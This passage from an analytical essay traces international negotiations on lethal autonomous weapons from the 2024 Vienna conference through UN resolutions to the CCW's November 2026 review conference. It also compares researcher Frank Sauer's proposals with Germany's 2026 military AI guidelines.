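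Austria counted more than 1,000 participants at the Vienna conference, including delegates from 144 states, and called it the largest global gathering yet on autonomous weapons. It followed regional conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Four expert panels covered the technology and the future of conflict; law and human control; ethics; and the wider relationship between people and machines.

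The major military powers also came, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Their presence is only weak evidence that they would join negotiations outside the CCW, because the conference did not ask them to commit to anything.

Sauer spoke on the second panel, "Human control and accountability under the law", alongside Cordula Dröge, the ICRC's chief legal officer, the Yale law professor Harold Koh, Arthur Mutambara of the University of Johannesburg and Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36. Bilgeri was one of the moderators. According to the provisional programme, the Vienna Conference's *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), the panel was to discuss which positive obligations would secure adequate human judgement and control, and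 how far human decisions are indispensable for holding people accountable.

The journalist Monika Ermert, in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*, reported some of what he said. Sauer repeated his established position that negotiators should give up the idea of banning a specific list of weapons. He said they should look at functions along the whole sequence of steps in an attack, since otherwise they would wrongly label many systems, such as Patriot, "killer robots". Moyes made the compatible point that an attacker need not understand every algorithm but must be able to judge what the weapon can do in the situation at hand, which requires limits on the area and time in which it operates. Moyes would ban any weapon that nobody can limit in this way.

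In his other reported remark, Sauer disagreed with the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, who had called this the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation", meaning that governments could still act before the weapons spread. Participants had been discussing software that lets a jammed drone in Ukraine make the final decision about its target. Sauer said that Moyes had warned against these systems years earlier. He thought the Oppenheimer moment was over and preferred to speak of a "Hiroshima moment".

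The difference matters because a preventive ban, such as Sauer had wanted in 2016, has to come before armies field the weapons, as the ban on blinding lasers did. If armies are already using autonomous weapons in a war, that model no longer fits well, and a treaty would have to take away weapons they already use. Others in Vienna judged the situation differently. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) described most of the weapons as ideas or prototypes, though it noted that the war in Ukraine had given a glimpse of their potential. Bilgeri took a middle position, writing that such weapons "or at least their preliminary stages" existed but that there was still some chance to act in advance.

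At the end Kmentt read out the chair's summary. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes its central demand, that "human control must prevail in the use of force". The summary also raised the danger that interactions between machines could cause escalation, long one of Sauer's main concerns. Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach of prohibiting systems that are unlawful or ethically unacceptable and regulating the rest. The summary contained a commitment to work urgently for "an international legal instrument", but it was the chair's own document and the 144 governments had not agreed to that wording. The organisers invited states to associate themselves with its key points, as Article 36's *Vienna Conference* explains.

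### Geneva or New York

The summary left open where states should negotiate such an instrument, and the participants disagreed on this. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the CCW process a "dead end" because Russia or another state could block any meaningful measure. He wanted states to negotiate a new treaty in the General Assembly. Ermert reports that the ICRC and Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, also favoured the Assembly. Human Rights Watch had argued in January that the Assembly would give more room to ethics, human rights and international stability, which it thought the CCW had neglected.

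Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, judged that most participants appeared to favour abandoning the CCW. He names Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that echoed Aguirre. But he reports them as supporting negotiations on a treaty, which a government can want without wanting to leave the CCW. Six months earlier, Pakistan had asked for a new protocol through the expert group, and South Africa had been protective of the group's work. Support for the Assembly as the forum was therefore probably narrower than support for a treaty. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

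The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made the case for Geneva in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*. He said that the important actors participate actively in the group and that its new mandate was more specific and ambitious than the earlier ones. He said he could not work miracles, but he believed tangible progress was possible. His argument about participation is sound, but each of those actors can block a text, and some had been doing so for years.

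Sauer's account of the group's March session also gave little sign of a breakthrough. Some delegations insisted on a precise definition of LAWS, others would settle for a general description, and still others needed neither. He had written in 2022 that diplomats in Geneva had stopped trying to define LAWS years earlier. That claim was too optimistic, whether the governments that reopened the question were confused or playing for time.

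A few months after the conference, Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the Vienna Center, proposed a compromise. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises his argument that a strict treaty without the hesitant states could wreck the existing talks and still have little practical effect. He advised supporters of a strict treaty to stay in those talks and seek a lenient binding treaty, with stricter voluntary measures alongside it. He admitted even this might fail. A lenient treaty might attract a country such as Japan or Australia, but Russia had told the First Committee it opposed any binding instrument.

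Austria did not insist on a particular forum. When Ermert asked whether the conference was the prelude to a separate process like the one on landmines, Kmentt answered that the discussions urgently needed to lead to negotiations, in whatever format was possible.

In his reported remarks in Vienna, Sauer discussed what a treaty should regulate but not where states should negotiate it. His seat on an Austrian panel and his interview with Aguirre's institute do not show that he supported the Assembly route. His latest known statement on the forum was still from 2022, when he called the CCW the decisive forum "aktuell noch", or for the time being. The phrase suggests that he could imagine another forum replacing it, but he did not say which.

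## The 2024 resolution and the return to Geneva, May 2024 to December 2026

The Vienna conference of April 2024 did not decide where states should negotiate a treaty. Austria and its partners first tried to give the General Assembly a larger role. When that led to only two days of talks, attention returned to Geneva and the CCW's review conference of November 2026. The review conference extended the expert talks by two years but did not open treaty negotiations.

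### The Secretary-General's report and Resolution 79/62

In August 2024, António Guterres released the report the Assembly had requested the year before. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Several governments asked for a specific ban on weapons that target people. Guterres renewed his call for new law by 2026 and expressed concern at the lack of progress in Geneva, as Minor noted in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024).

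His deadline was hard to reconcile with the CCW's calendar, because the expert group's mandate ran until the end of 2026 and covered only the "elements of an instrument". A treaty could be ready in time only if the experts finished early or states negotiated it elsewhere.

Austria proposed a second resolution that autumn. The UN General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, with 166 states in favour, 3 against and 15 abstaining, according to its voting record. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, abstained, as did China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour.

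Six of the abstentions were new, all from one region: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Minor, who works for Article 36, suggests that fear of armed conflict and a wish to keep military options open could partly explain the pattern. If she is right, the vote fits Sauer's argument that the weapons' military value is the main obstacle to rules. It would also show that this value matters to smaller countries that feel threatened by Russia, not just to great powers seeking an advantage.

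The resolution asked for "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. It did not open negotiations because, according to Human Rights Watch, a small group of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. Every UN member could join the consultations, as could the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. Participants could discuss subjects that the experts in Geneva had barely covered, such as human rights and the spread of the weapons. Many Caribbean and Pacific states that had no delegation in Geneva or did not belong to the CCW could take part in New York.

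But the consultations were to last only two days. Minor attributes the limit to a concerted push by states that opposed any talks outside the CCW, presumably because they would be unable to veto any results. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) that Kmentt, the Austrian disarmament director, regretted the limit but welcomed the new venue. Kmentt wanted the Assembly to build pressure while the expert group moved on to negotiations.

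### The talks in New York

Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, compared with 144 in Vienna a year earlier. Britain helped lead a joint statement there calling the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Moyes, of Article 36, argued in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) that the statement was meant to stop states from discussing the issue away from Geneva.

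The consultations did not lead to another round. The Assembly's next resolution noted them "with appreciation" and encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", but set no place or date.

Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explained why many governments would not go further. Several Western states shared his frustration with the CCW but feared a treaty that would bind them but not the major powers. He answered that the military advantage of a weapon beyond human control is "unclear at best", and that a government which waits for everyone to join must accept, in its own arsenal or an enemy's, weapons that it believes would break the law of war.

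His first answer is hard to reconcile with Sauer and Werner's example of the Lancet, a Russian munition that jamming can no longer stop on its final approach. The two positions are compatible only if a treaty would still allow such a weapon within set limits on its targets, area and flight time. How much an army would have to give up therefore depends on how strictly the treaty defines human control. Kmentt conceded that there was "not yet a sufficient partnership" to take up the subject elsewhere.

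### The rolling text and Resolution 80/57

A partnership did form inside the CCW, around the rolling text, the working draft in which the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded where he saw broad agreement. The November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and possible duties to ensure that control. It thus followed the two-tier approach but did not explicitly address weapons that target people.

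In September 2025, 42 states declared the text ready for formal negotiations. Brazil led the group, which included France, Germany, fourteen other NATO members and three CCW observers. In 2018, Germany had still wanted to begin with a political declaration. Britain, the United States and all six eastern European countries that had abstained in New York did not join.

Moyes thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations, or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

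The Assembly's third resolution backed the work in Geneva. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The plenary adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/57. The Assembly called the rolling text "a significant milestone" and urged the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It put autonomous weapons on its agenda for 2026 but arranged no new talks of its own.

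Stop Killer Robots was extremely disappointed that the resolution again did not launch negotiations. France and Germany did not co-sponsor it, although both had just called for negotiations in the CCW. This does not prove that they opposed a role for the Assembly, but it fits the wider pattern, in which many governments had come to want negotiations and far fewer were ready to hold them outside Geneva.

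### Germany's rules of April 2026

Germany meanwhile adopted something close to the national guideline that Sauer had demanded in 2022. The defence ministry had worked on AI guidelines for years. Its concept, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), took effect on 9 April, and Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported on it in May. The concept covers all uses of AI in the ministry and the armed forces, from office work to weapons.

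In July 2026, Sauer wrote two articles on new rules for weapon autonomy, one with Vanessa Vohs. The following comparison uses his 2022 proposal and is not his own assessment.

| | Sauer's proposed directive (2022) | Defence ministry's concept (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does control require a person to act in each attack? | No for a frigate's missile defence, yes for infantry munitions in a city | Not always; people take part "whenever possible", and more in cities than at sea or in air combat |
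| Weapons that exclusively target people | Germany renounces them | No renunciation in the section on human control |
| Level of detail | Procedures for each setting, from frigate to infantry platoon | One general list of conditions |

The ministry agrees with Sauer on the basic idea. Its concept distinguishes human control from human interaction, and the necessary degree of interaction varies with the surroundings. To keep control, people must understand how a weapon works and what effects it has. They must also set its mission in advance, including target types, area and duration, and they remain responsible for the result.

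The list omits the ability to intervene after launch, one of Sauer and Werner's three conditions in 2024. A munition that flies on after losing its radio link could meet the ministry's conditions if an officer had set its target type, area and flight time beforehand, but it would not meet Sauer and Werner's. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper that the Bundestag, the German parliament, produced for one of its members, is closer to them on this point. It includes monitoring and effective intervention among its criteria for human control and discusses lost links as a special case.

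The ministry's definition of LAWS differs even more from Sauer's approach. A weapon counts only if its main purpose is to use lethal force against people alone and if it perceives, assesses, decides, acts and learns without any human influence or control. A drone that hunts people over a town would fall outside this definition if it did not learn, or if an officer had limited its search area. A state that promised to outlaw LAWS in this sense would give up almost nothing. Sauer had long criticised such attempts to separate LAWS from all other weapons.

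Sauer had hoped that a German guideline would give the country more influence abroad. The concept serves that purpose, since Germany and France want all CCW members to commit to similar conditions. But Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, that the government was also pressing internationally for more leeway for autonomous weapons. Germany could therefore use its guideline to promote a lenient standard as well as a strict one.

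In *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* (2026), the journalist Thomas Wiegold observed that the idea of context-dependent human control had passed from the expert debate in Geneva into the German concept. The talks had therefore affected at least one army's rules without producing a treaty, though that army's government already favoured some regulation.

### The experts' final report

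On 25 August 2026 Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric issued another joint appeal. Their original goal of a finished treaty by the end of the year was already out of reach, and they now aimed to get formal negotiations started in November.

The expert group ended its work in the early hours of 5 September. Its report characterises LAWS, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations but described the text as "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version

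- no longer refers to the design and development of weapons,
- covers only the law of war instead of all international law,
- leaves out ethical considerations,
- drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

These are serious losses by the standards of Sauer's work. Control by design needs rules on how engineers build a weapon, predictability is among the conditions he set with Werner, and his argument from human dignity is an ethical one. Most of what survived is a duty to use weapons in accordance with the existing law of war, which Russia had said in 2019 was enough.

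Political support had grown even as the text shrank. By September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, backed a move to negotiations. Influential states such as France and Germany had joined the call a year earlier. Rosert and Sauer had cited about a third of states as the threshold for a norm to spread rapidly, and 76 is well over a third of the UN's 193 members. By that measure, the process was more mature than in 2020, when they had counted thirty supporters.

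Seventy votes would be a majority of the CCW's 128 members but short of the two-thirds that Rosert had proposed in place of consensus, which would take 86 votes if every member voted.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in pressing states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Halfway through the week the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

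The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning, after a night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Jurist also blames the United States. Because one objection was enough to stop the mandate, it is uncertain whether the United States would have blocked it alone.

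The expert group is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, rather than negotiate a treaty. States will decide whether to make the instrument a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the group has a draft.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and as delaying a ban on weapons that target people. Ziegler (2026) described the outcome in drier terms in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

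The wording gives the Swiss view some support. From 2023 the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. But the conference mostly postponed the dispute over whether the instrument will bind anyone. None of the objectors had to accept that it will. Russia and the United States kept their veto over each provision, and they can use it again in 2028 when the group has to settle the legal form.

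The outcome is close to what Sauer expected in 2021, since the new mandate could still lead to nothing more than "soft law". He also expected that if the talks failed, calls to move them elsewhere would increase.

### Leaving the CCW

Campaigners had made such calls well before November 2026. Minor argued in December 2024 that states would have to negotiate any new rules in another forum, either the General Assembly or an independent process. She expected little of the useful work in the rolling text to survive a consensus decision. The cuts of September 2026 confirmed much of her warning, although the text kept its basic provisions on human control.

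A year later, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use the review conference to start negotiations immediately "with all those who are willing to do so", which leaves open the possibility of talks without Russia or the United States.

Governments were more cautious. Kmentt wrote in early 2025 of a cross-regional partnership with the confidence "to break out of the procedural deadlock", but Austria still sought a protocol within the CCW at the review conference. The new mandate makes moving the talks outside the CCW harder to justify in the short term. Minor had noted that some states wanted to let the previous mandate finish before trying anything else, and those states can now give the same reason until the end of 2028.
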